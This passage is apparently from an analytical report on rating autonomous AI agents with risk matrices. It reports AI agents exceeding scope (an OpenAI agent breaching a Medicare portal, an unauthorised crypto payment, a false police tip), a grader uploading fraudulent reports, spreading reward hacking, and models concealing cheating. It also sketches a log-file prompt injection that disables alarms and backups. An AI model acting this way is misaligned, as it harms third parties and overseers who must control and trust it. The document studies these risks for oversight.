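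Anthropic measured this more directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. When the company ran the same commands past a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks risky actions, the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

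These results are consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. But no group of testers reviewed commands from a human colleague, so boredom with repeated requests could also explain the results. The testers also had less to lose than engineers protecting their own systems. And Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as Claude Code's default for many customers in August 2026.

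Data from real use suggest the same thing, although they are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. "Seriously harmful" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they were doing.

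The experiment's figures give a rough estimate for the operations agent. If an engineer had to approve every action and caught harmful ones at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, the agent would do harm about once every nine years instead of once every eight. With a classifier that caught 89%, it would do harm about once every 73 years. Harmful commands that look routine would be harder to catch than the planted ones. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions.

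Adding the engineer could lower the operations agent's influence from high to low in the FDA's matrix, which would greatly change the rating but hardly change the risk. An engineer who approved 50 actions a day would end each day at the number of requests after which the testers caught only 5%, though breaks between requests might help.

Approval works better when requests are rare and the approver has independent information. An engineer who reviews one repair plan a day can look up the affected system, so a lower influence rating is fair. A company could also require approval only for the actions that matter most. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so a person who reviewed only those would see far fewer requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

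An overseer should therefore not lower the influence rating just because a system has an approval step. The overseer could plant harmless test requests, as the experiment did, and count how many the approvers catch.

### Do narrow permissions limit influence?

An agent that can only restart one server cannot delete a customer database, however much influence it has over the restarts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability, and the same is true of an agent's action space. If developers keep the action space small, rating every independent agent's influence as "high" may not matter.

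This defence depends on the agent staying within its limits. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents went beyond theirs.

The best-documented incident began on 19 June, when OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. Australia's prime minister also said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

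Like the research agent in the table, this agent was given the task of finding information. An assessor who read only the task description would have concluded that the agent couldn't change anything, but it could act on whatever it could reach over the internet.

Harmless assignments have led to unauthorised actions in other cases besides the Medicare one. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided, and made a payment from it to complete a task. In October, a model assigned to grade another model's work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The influence factor was designed for systems that supply evidence, as a grader does, but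 this grader also took an action of its own.

Written instructions also limit an agent less than they appear to. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators.

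The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models ran commands on outside servers or accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some models got around limits in Anthropic's own tool for fetching web pages, so restrictions built into software can fail too. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

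Sometimes the limits on an agent's actions exist only in the design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An assessor who read the test plan would have rated the agent as having a much smaller action space than it had.

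It is hard to say how often agents exceed their scope. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the model might have had internet access. The rate was far higher in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had given the model a hacking challenge, deliberately enabled internet access, and tested it without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent doing ordinary maintenance with its safeguards on.

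The companies were also slow to discover some of the cases. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, and the company told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September. OpenAI discovered the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment from June in September. An overseer who relied on incident reports to learn which actions an agent can actually take could therefore be months behind.

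Narrow permissions may still be useful, since most of the agents in these cases had a narrow task but broad access, and both companies responded by restricting the access. Forlini reports that OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. For the operations agent, the equivalent would be database permissions that make it impossible to delete customer records, which are much stronger than an instruction not to delete them. The overseer would also need someone to test those permissions, since the configuration might not match the design.

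Such limits can make an agent much safer by shrinking its action space, but they don't lower its influence. If the company removed the operations agent's permission to delete customer records, the agent would still choose and carry out its remaining actions alone, so its influence rating would stay "high".

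## What "consequence" means over a long series of actions

If every independent agent has "high" influence, such agents can differ in the FDA's matrix only by decision consequence. The FDA defines that factor for one wrong decision, but the operations agent takes 12,500 consequential actions a year.

An overseer could rate the worst action the agent might take. The consequence would then be "high", but so would the consequence for an agent that accessed the database once a year. Or the overseer could rate a typical mistake, such as a needless restart, and get a low rating that leaves out rare disasters. Neither rating depends on how many actions the agent takes, how long a mistake goes unnoticed or whether one mistake leads to another.

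### A formula borrowed from banking

Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, adapted their breakdown of an agent's expected harm from a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, multiplied by the share of the debt the bank fails to recover and by the amount owed at the time. For an agent, the formula becomes:

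expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The formula covers one "episode", a bounded stretch of work such as a customer session in which the agent makes several tool calls. It also covers one kind of harm at a time, because Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to measure lost dollars, exposed customer records and regulatory breaches in a common unit. The result is approximate, since multiplying averages is accurate only if the three factors vary independently.

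Blast radius corresponds to the amount the borrower owes. Because customers in trouble draw on credit lines they had left unused, banks count part of the unused credit as exposure. Nagaraj and Lee treat an agent's unused permissions the same way. If the operations agent normally edits one table but holds a password that opens the whole database, its blast radius under stress is closer to the whole database.

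In the FDA's matrix, decision consequence combines severity and blast radius. Neither factor covers the probability of a harmful action, which depends on how many actions the agent takes.

### How the chance of harm grows

Suppose each action has the same hazard, h, and that no action affects another. One action is then harmless with probability 1 − h, two actions are both harmless with probability (1 − h)², and T actions are all harmless with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one harmful action is what remains:

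P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

For the operations agent, with its assumed hazard of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these results:

| Period | Actions | Chance of at least one harmful action | Average number of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| One year | 12,500 | 11.8% | 0.125 |
| Two years | 25,000 | 22.1% | 0.25 |
| Ten years | 125,000 | 71.3% | 1.25 |

At first the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, then it levels off because it can never exceed 100%. If the chance over one period is P, the chance over two such periods is 2P − P², which is always less than double. The operations agent's chance rises from 11.8% over one year to 22.1% over two, slightly less than the 23.5% that doubling would give. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when the hazard is small, but their formula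 implies the opposite.

The average number of harmful actions, h × T, keeps growing as T increases. A second wrong deletion does further damage, but in P(T) a period with two harmful actions counts the same as a period with one. An overseer who wants to estimate the average loss over many years should therefore use the average number instead of P(T).

The difference is easy to see across many firms. If 1,000 firms each ran a copy of the operations agent, they would suffer about 125 harmful actions a year in total, and about 118 firms would have at least one. The average would still be 125 even if a shared fault made many of the failures happen in the same week.

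### One agent in several cells

These numbers make a matrix hard to fill in, because the rating depends on what counts as one unit. The table below applies the likelihood bands of SP 800-30, NIST's cybersecurity guide, to the operations agent and assumes that any harmful action would have a "very high" impact.

| What the overseer rates | Harmful actions a year | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
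| The agent's database work at one firm (half its actions) | 0.06 | Very low | Low |
| All its work at one firm | 0.125 | Low | Moderate |
| All its work at 10 firms | 1.25 | Moderate | High |
| All its work at 100 firms | 12.5 | High | Very high |
| All its work at 1,000 firms | 125 | Very high | Very high |

The model, its permissions and its hazard per action are the same in every row. An overseer who rates the database work and the server work separately gets two low risks, while one who rates them together gets a moderate risk. If company policy lets a junior manager accept low risks, that manager could accept the two risks rated separately but not the combined risk.

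An agent's work has no natural unit like the single participant or vial in the FDA's drug examples, so a rating means little unless it states the period, the number of actions and the number of deployments it covers.

### When errors build on each other

The formula for P(T) describes accumulation, in which the agent gets many independent chances to fail. Compounding differs because an early error changes what the later steps act on, which raises the hazard of those steps.

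Suppose the operations agent wrongly notes that a live server is a spare. It may later clear the server's disks, move backups onto it or switch it off to save money. Each of these steps would be sensible if the note were true. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent may "repeat or compound the error before a person notices". Their examples include a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service and a cloud misconfiguration that leads to data loss.

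In a hypothetical example, each initial error leaves behind a false note or a bad setting that makes 1 in 100 of the agent's later actions harmful until someone corrects it. If an engineer corrects it after one day, the agent has taken 50 more actions, of which 0.5 are harmful on average. If nobody notices for 20 working days, the agent has taken 1,000 more actions, of which 10 are harmful on average.

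The chance that a year contains at least one harmful action is still about 12%. But the slow correction raises the average number of harmful actions a year from 0.125 to about 1.4, so the bad years are much worse. An overseer who entered "12% a year" for likelihood and the damage of one error for severity would miss most of the expected harm.

Consequences can also compound across agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. "Reward hacking" means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

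The effect outlasted the record. Vaid gave some of the agents a new problem and an empty record, and 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty. If a company runs several agents on one system, undoing a bad action may therefore not undo its influence on the agents that saw it.

### Experiments on long tasks

Whether the hazard stays constant during a long task is an empirical question. Most of the experiments count failures, but an agent can fail without damaging anything, so these counts are better evidence of how the hazard changes over time than of how large it is.

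Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. The 170 tasks came mainly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The results fitted well with a very simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task.

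Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one of them means failing the task, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. He cautioned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

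In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he changed his mind and accepted a reanalysis that allowed the hazard to rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means a constant hazard, and lower values mean a falling one. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggests that both become less likely to fail the further they get, and that the hazard falls faster for people.

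The reanalysis also showed that we can learn little about high reliability from these data. Two curves that fit about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. An overseer who needs to know whether the hazard is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 is concerned with failures far rarer than 1 in 100.

The hazard may appear to fall only because the data compare different tasks. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that each task in such data has only one length, so an analyst compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are easier than others. The long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, so the average hazard will appear to fall with length even though it doesn't fall within any task. Zhao proves that the curves researchers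 usually fit to these data, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

To get around this problem, Zhao gave a model the same steps in a short task and a long one. Each task was a chain of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model attempted 100 different chains eight times each at both lengths. It got all 24 steps of the short chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain.

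Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model also did 31.5 percentage points worse on the shared steps of a longer chain. When Zhao restarted the first model from the correct value at step 24, its error rate on the second half fell to about the level of a short task. Both models were openly available and did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent maintaining servers.

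In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's errors make further errors more likely. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the first experiment, answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

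The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models performed better with long histories, but not with error-filled ones. This may be because language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and a history full of errors makes another error likely.

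"Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this effect. They could also do far more steps at once. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Sinha and colleagues note that their task is much simpler than an agent's real work, which involves many possible actions and may allow several correct plans.

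Together, the experiments give reason to check whether a hazard measured in short tests still holds in long sessions. Two agents that each take 12,500 actions a year could have different hazards if one works in sessions of 20 actions and the other in sessions of 2,000. The experiments also suggest breaking long jobs into shorter ones and verifying the state of the system before each new start, a safeguard that people would not think of from a severity rating alone.

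### How often agents misbehave in tests

Published measurements of misbehaviour use a different unit from the hazard per action. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and a run can contain many actions.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates for 20 models that range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

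These rates should not go into the formula for P(T) as hazards in ordinary use, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios as safety tests and many kinds of cheating would not damage a company's systems. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows that replacing one model with another could change an agent's rate of misbehaviour by a factor of nearly 80, at least in tests like these, without changing either of the FDA's two factors.

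Faisal describes one scenario close to the operations agent's work. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Users describe similar events in real work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of the reports as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about an uneventful day. The collection also can't be used to estimate a hazard, because there is no count of all the actions the agents took.

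The ratings show that the harm varies widely. The classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or as minor, recoverable losses. It rated 17% as significant, meaning recovery had a real cost, and 3.4%, or 121 incidents, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. A single severity rating for "agent misbehaves" would either overstate the harm in most incidents or understate it in the 121 worst.

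### Why the speed of detection matters

The scale in that collection depends largely on whether someone could repair the damage. Nagaraj and Lee build the same idea into their definition of severity:

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

recoverability = probability of timely detection × probability of repair once detected

Magnitude is the damage if nobody repairs anything. When blast radius is a separate factor, magnitude has to be the damage per record or per account. Otherwise, the formula would count the size of the accident twice.

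Suppose the operations agent deletes 200,000 customer records, each of which would cost $10 to reconstruct by hand. The company keeps backups for seven days, and restoring one works 95% of the time. If an engineer checks the database every day, they always find the deletion in time, so recoverability is 95% and severity is $0.50 per record. If the engineer checks only every 28 days, the chance of finding the deletion while a good backup exists is one in four, so recoverability falls to about 24% and severity rises to about $7.60 per record.

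If every harmful action were a deletion of this kind, the same agent with the same permissions would cause expected harm of about $12,000 a year with daily checks and about $179,000 a year with checks every 28 days. An overseer who rated the consequence of "deleting the customer records" would probably choose the top band in both cases.

Delay causes other damage too. Customers keep placing orders after the deletion, so restoring an old backup may erase newer records, and the agent may take further steps that rely on the damaged data. For some harm, such as the agent sending customer records to an outsider, recoverability is close to zero however quickly the company finds out.

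An overseer also shouldn't count on the agent to report its own mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. When the testers later asked the models about the cheating, most did not admit it. The AI Security Institute treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

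Some risk ratings for agents include recoverability but wrongly judge it by field of work. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers, the highest for irreversible harm and the next for significant but recoverable harm. They put healthcare in the highest tier and code deployment in the second. But whether a company can recover from a bad deployment depends on its backups and on how soon someone notices the problem. If the operations agent can delete the backups as well as the database, the company could lose its records for good.

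### Self-correction and yearly ratings

Defenders of a simpler rating can reply that agents also correct their own errors. An agent that stops the wrong server may see an alarm and restart the server within seconds. The constant-hazard formula doesn't account for such corrections. Neither does the measure Sinha and colleagues used, which counts a run as failed after one mistake even if the model later fixes it.

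This is a good reason to measure self-correction, but self-correction offers limited protection against the worst outcomes. If the operations agent noticed and reversed half of its harmful actions at random, its chance of lasting harm would fall from about 12% to 6% a year. In practice, the agent would reverse easy cases, such as a stopped server, more often than hard ones, such as a deletion without a backup. The remaining harms would be fewer but more serious on average. An overseer should count self-correction only once, either as a lower hazard or as higher recoverability.

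The overseer can also rate a whole year of work, as SP 800-30's yearly bands allow, so that the likelihood accounts for the number of actions. This solves the problem of counting actions for a single company with a steady workload.

The workload may not stay steady, though. If the company let the operations agent take 500 actions a day instead of 50, the average would rise from one harmful action every eight years to 1.25 a year. Under SP 800-30, a "very high" impact would then make the risk high instead of moderate, even though nobody had changed the model or its permissions. A yearly rating therefore needs a limit on the number of actions, and someone has to rate the agent again if it exceeds that limit.

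A year's 12,500 actions could also have several different consequences, such as a two-minute outage, a deletion that an engineer reverses within hours, or a false note that corrupts the database for a month. If the overseer rates these events separately, the operations agent falls in several cells of the matrix.

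## What is lost when two ratings are combined into one

Even if the overseer rates each of the operations agent's possible accidents separately and estimates every likelihood and severity correctly, reading a single risk level off the table discards information, because the level depends only on the bands in which the two estimates fall. Cox showed in 2008 that this can put risks in the wrong order, so that a company spends its time on the smaller ones.

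In his argument, Cox treats the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its severity. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk this way, but it is the usual definition in work on matrices.

### Coarse cells and wrong rankings

The simplest matrix has two bands on each axis. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the designer divides each scale at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both values are above 0.5, "low" if both are below it, and "medium" otherwise. For an agent with access to a customer database, a severity of 1 could mean losing every record and 0.5 losing half of them.

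Suppose agent A has a 49% chance of losing 49% of the records within a year. Both values are below the cut, so the matrix rates its risk as low. Agent B has a 51% chance of losing 1% of the records, and the matrix rates its risk as medium. The matrix therefore ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is 24% of the records (0.49 × 0.49) and B's is 0.51% (0.51 × 0.01), which makes A's about 47 times as large.

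Matrices in official standards can produce the same error. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. An ounce counts as negligible damage, so the small leak gets a medium rating and the large one a high rating. Over a week, however, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

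A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls *range compression*. In the two-by-two matrix, "low" covers every product from zero to almost 0.25. The compression has no limit if the top band is open-ended. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of a 2014 paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil and gas industry, describes a matrix whose top severity band begins at $20 million. A $20 million loss falls in the same band as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo well blowout.

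Errors and compression together give a matrix *poor resolution*, meaning that it can reliably rank only a few pairs of risks. If risks are spread evenly over the two-by-two matrix, two risks picked at random have the same rating 37.5% of the time, so the matrix doesn't rank them. In another 50% of pairs, one risk is medium and the other is low or high, so the ranking may be wrong. Only the remaining 12.5% of pairs, with one high risk and one low risk, are certain to be in the right order. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

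Adding more bands does not remove the errors. If we divide both axes of NIST's SP 800-30 table into five equal bands from 0 to 1, a risk with "very high" likelihood and "low" impact can have a product of up to 0.4, but it is rated low. A risk with "low" likelihood and "very high" impact can have a product as small as 0.16, but it is rated moderate.

A designer might defend that choice as deliberate caution about severe events. This is reasonable, but the rating then reflects a judgement about how much worse severe losses are, and the overseer needs to know that. Cox likewise advises using matrices only with a careful explanation of the judgements built into them.

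### The rules for a consistent matrix

Cox also worked out how good a matrix can be. He set three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains for non-mathematicians. Red usually marks the highest risk level, green the lowest and yellow anything in between.

**Weak consistency** means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. A matrix that cannot separate the largest risks from the smallest is of little use. This requirement rules out many layouts, because a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since a higher probability makes up for a lower severity. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve through the middle of a shared edge cuts across both cells, and some risks in the green cell would be larger than some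 in the red cell. The bottom row and left column cannot contain red cells either, because their cells include probabilities or severities close to zero.

**Betweenness** means that if probability and severity both rise gradually, the rating passes through yellow between green (low) and red (high). Otherwise, a tiny change in the estimates could turn the best rating into the worst. No two-by-two matrix meets this condition. In the example above, moving from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.51) changes the rating directly from low to high.

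**Consistent colouring** means that risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, because the sloping curves of equal risk cut across the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells. Cox therefore applied the condition only to red and green, and let yellow cells contain a mixture.

Only one three-by-three layout with three colours meets all the conditions:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
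|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one consistent layout, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in the four cells at the top right, and yellow elsewhere. The colours were inconsistent in most of the 30 oil and gas papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined, according to JPT. For example, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

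Even the consistent layout makes ranking errors. With three equal bands, a 30% chance of the worst possible loss is green, while a 35% chance of a loss about a third as large is yellow, even though the first risk has the larger product of probability and loss (0.3 versus about 0.12, counting the worst loss as 1).

The layout also puts every improbable event in the lowest category, however severe it is. Few overseers would want to put the loss of all customer records in that category. They could colour the corner for severe but improbable events yellow, much as the FDA did in Drug B's case, but the matrix would then no longer meet Cox's conditions. A designer has to choose between ranking risks consistently by expected loss and taking extra care over severe ones.

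The conditions apply directly to NIST's likelihood and impact, but only by analogy to the FDA's two factors. Those factors leave out the model's error rate, so multiplying them does not give an expected loss to check the ranking against.

### When the worst accidents are the rarest

The errors so far are occasional. A matrix can also rank risks less accurately than a coin toss if the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". To see how this happens, suppose that the severity of every risk equals 0.75 minus its probability, and use the two-by-two matrix again:

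| Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The matrix rates a risk as low when its probability is between 0.25 and 0.5, and all of those risks have products above 0.125. All the medium risks have products below 0.125, so whenever the matrix ranks one risk above another, it puts them in the wrong order. If the probabilities are spread evenly and the overseer tosses a coin to settle ties, the overseer will rank only 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for every pair.

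Real risks do not lie exactly on such a line, but more serious accidents are often less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk management itself produces this pattern, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious accidents.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood in Canada. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, negative as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still ranked the infections sensibly. For example, Epstein-Barr virus was rated medium and had a larger calculated risk than any infection rated low. The low category did show heavy range compression, since its largest risk was about 1,000 times its smallest. They found a clear reversal only after adding invented data points that fitted the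 trend. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

AI agents probably show the same negative pattern. In the user reports described earlier, minor incidents far outnumbered severe ones. Companies strengthen the pattern when they require approval for dangerous actions but let an agent do routine work alone. An overseer who lists the operations agent's possible accidents should expect many frequent small ones and a few rare large ones, and a matrix is least reliable for that mix. The blood study suggests that the ranking may still be usable. The overseer can check by multiplying rough estimates of frequency and severity for a few accidents and comparing the resulting order with the matrix's.

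### Small risks that add up

A matrix has no rule for adding risks together. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, the international standard on risk assessment techniques lists this among the method's limitations, because nobody can say how many low risks make a medium one.

This matters more for agents than for most systems because an agent can fail in so many ways. Suppose the operations agent takes 500 consequential actions a day, the workload that raised its overall risk to high, and an average of 1.25 actions a year are harmful. The overseer lists 20 different mistakes, each equally likely and each with a "very high" impact. Each mistake then happens 0.0625 times a year on average, which is a "very low" likelihood and therefore a low risk under SP 800-30. The list shows 20 low risks, even though the agent's overall risk is high.

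More detailed lists thus make an agent look safer, although detail is usually useful. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) advises users to state the consequence, asset, source and event for every risk, because nobody can rate something as vague as "compromise of sensitive information". This helps when choosing safeguards, but the overseer then needs a separate estimate of the agent's total risk.

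Rating methods designed for agents have the same problem. *MATRA* (2026) rates attacks on AI agents by combining a likelihood and an impact in a table. When an attacker has several routes to the same objective, the method uses the likelihood of the most promising one, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the easiest route. This works for a single attempt, but if an attacker can try ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The method also covers accidents such as hallucinations, where nobody chooses a route and every possible route adds to the overall likelihood.

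### Harms with no common unit

The operations agent could interrupt a service, delete records or leak them to an outsider. To rate these harms on one severity scale, the overseer has to decide how many minutes of interruption are as bad as one leaked record.

The wording of most severity scales implies how different kinds of harm compare, without stating it. Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a widely used engineering method, for putting annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions and safety failures on one scale from 1 to 10. Talbot suggests rating each kind of consequence separately and using the highest rating. This avoids deciding how much of one kind of harm equals another, but an agent that could cause serious data loss, a serious leak and a serious outage gets the same severity rating as an agent that could cause only one of them.

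An overseer could instead convert everything to money. Nagaraj and Lee object that fixed conversion rates hide a value judgement. Companies already make such judgements when they divide a budget between backups and privacy protection, so stating the rate openly could be an improvement. But the sum still wouldn't show which safeguards an agent needs. Two agents with the same "high" rating may need entirely different protection, since backups limit the damage from a deletion but not from a leak. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about safeguards in general, noting that a company's capacity to review actions cannot replace the ability to reverse them.

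### Factors that move together

When an overseer rates two factors separately and then combines them, the combined rating can be far too low if both factors tend to be bad at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee call this *wrong-way risk*, a term from banking. A bank faces it when a trading partner owes the most just as it becomes likely to default.

When several risk factors worsen together for an agent, the usual cause would be an attack. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a log file that the operations agent will read. If the agent follows them, it deletes customer records, which raises the hazard per action. It also switches off the alarms and erases the backups, which lowers recoverability. It does this with an administrator password stored on the server, which widens the blast radius from one table to the whole database. These changes happen together because the attacker wants to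 do as much damage as possible and can use the agent's permissions to cause all of them.

Multiplying the averages of separate risk factors understates expected harm when the factors rise together. Suppose the probability of harm, the share of damage that nobody can repair and the blast radius are each measured relative to an ordinary day, when they equal 1. An attack happens on one day in ten and triples all three. Each factor then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and the product of the three averages is about 1.7. But harm on the day of an attack is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the ordinary level, so the true average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 27 = 3.6. Multiplying the separate averages therefore misses more than half of the expected harm.

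Nagaraj and Lee got a similar ratio from a more detailed simulation of 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm. In the 3% of sessions that were attacked, the chance of a financially harmful action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, recoverability fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew to 2.5 times normal. Multiplying the averages of these factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real attacks. The gap would be smaller if attacks were milder, and it would vanish if only one of the factors changed.

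The FDA's draft tells people to determine model influence and decision consequence independently, which does not mean the two are statistically independent. But the draft leaves out cybersecurity risk, so the matrix omits the main reason an agent's factors would move together. If an overseer applied the same method to the operations agent, the two ratings would not show that the agent is most likely to do harm when the harm is hardest to repair.

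Systems that only give advice are less exposed. An attacker who corrupts a diagnostic program can make its estimate wrong, but usually has no control over the patient's other tests or the doctor's judgement. The operations agent, however, may hold permissions for the database, the alarms and the backups. Separating those permissions would make the factors less dependent on each other.

Several things can go wrong at once even without an attacker. During a major outage, the monitoring may be offline, the agent may face a situation nobody tested, and a hurried engineer may grant it extra permissions. An overseer can account for this by entering "ordinary work", "outage" and "attack" in the matrix as separate events, each with its own likelihood and severity. But someone must first think of those conditions and estimate how often each occurs.

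### How people read matrices

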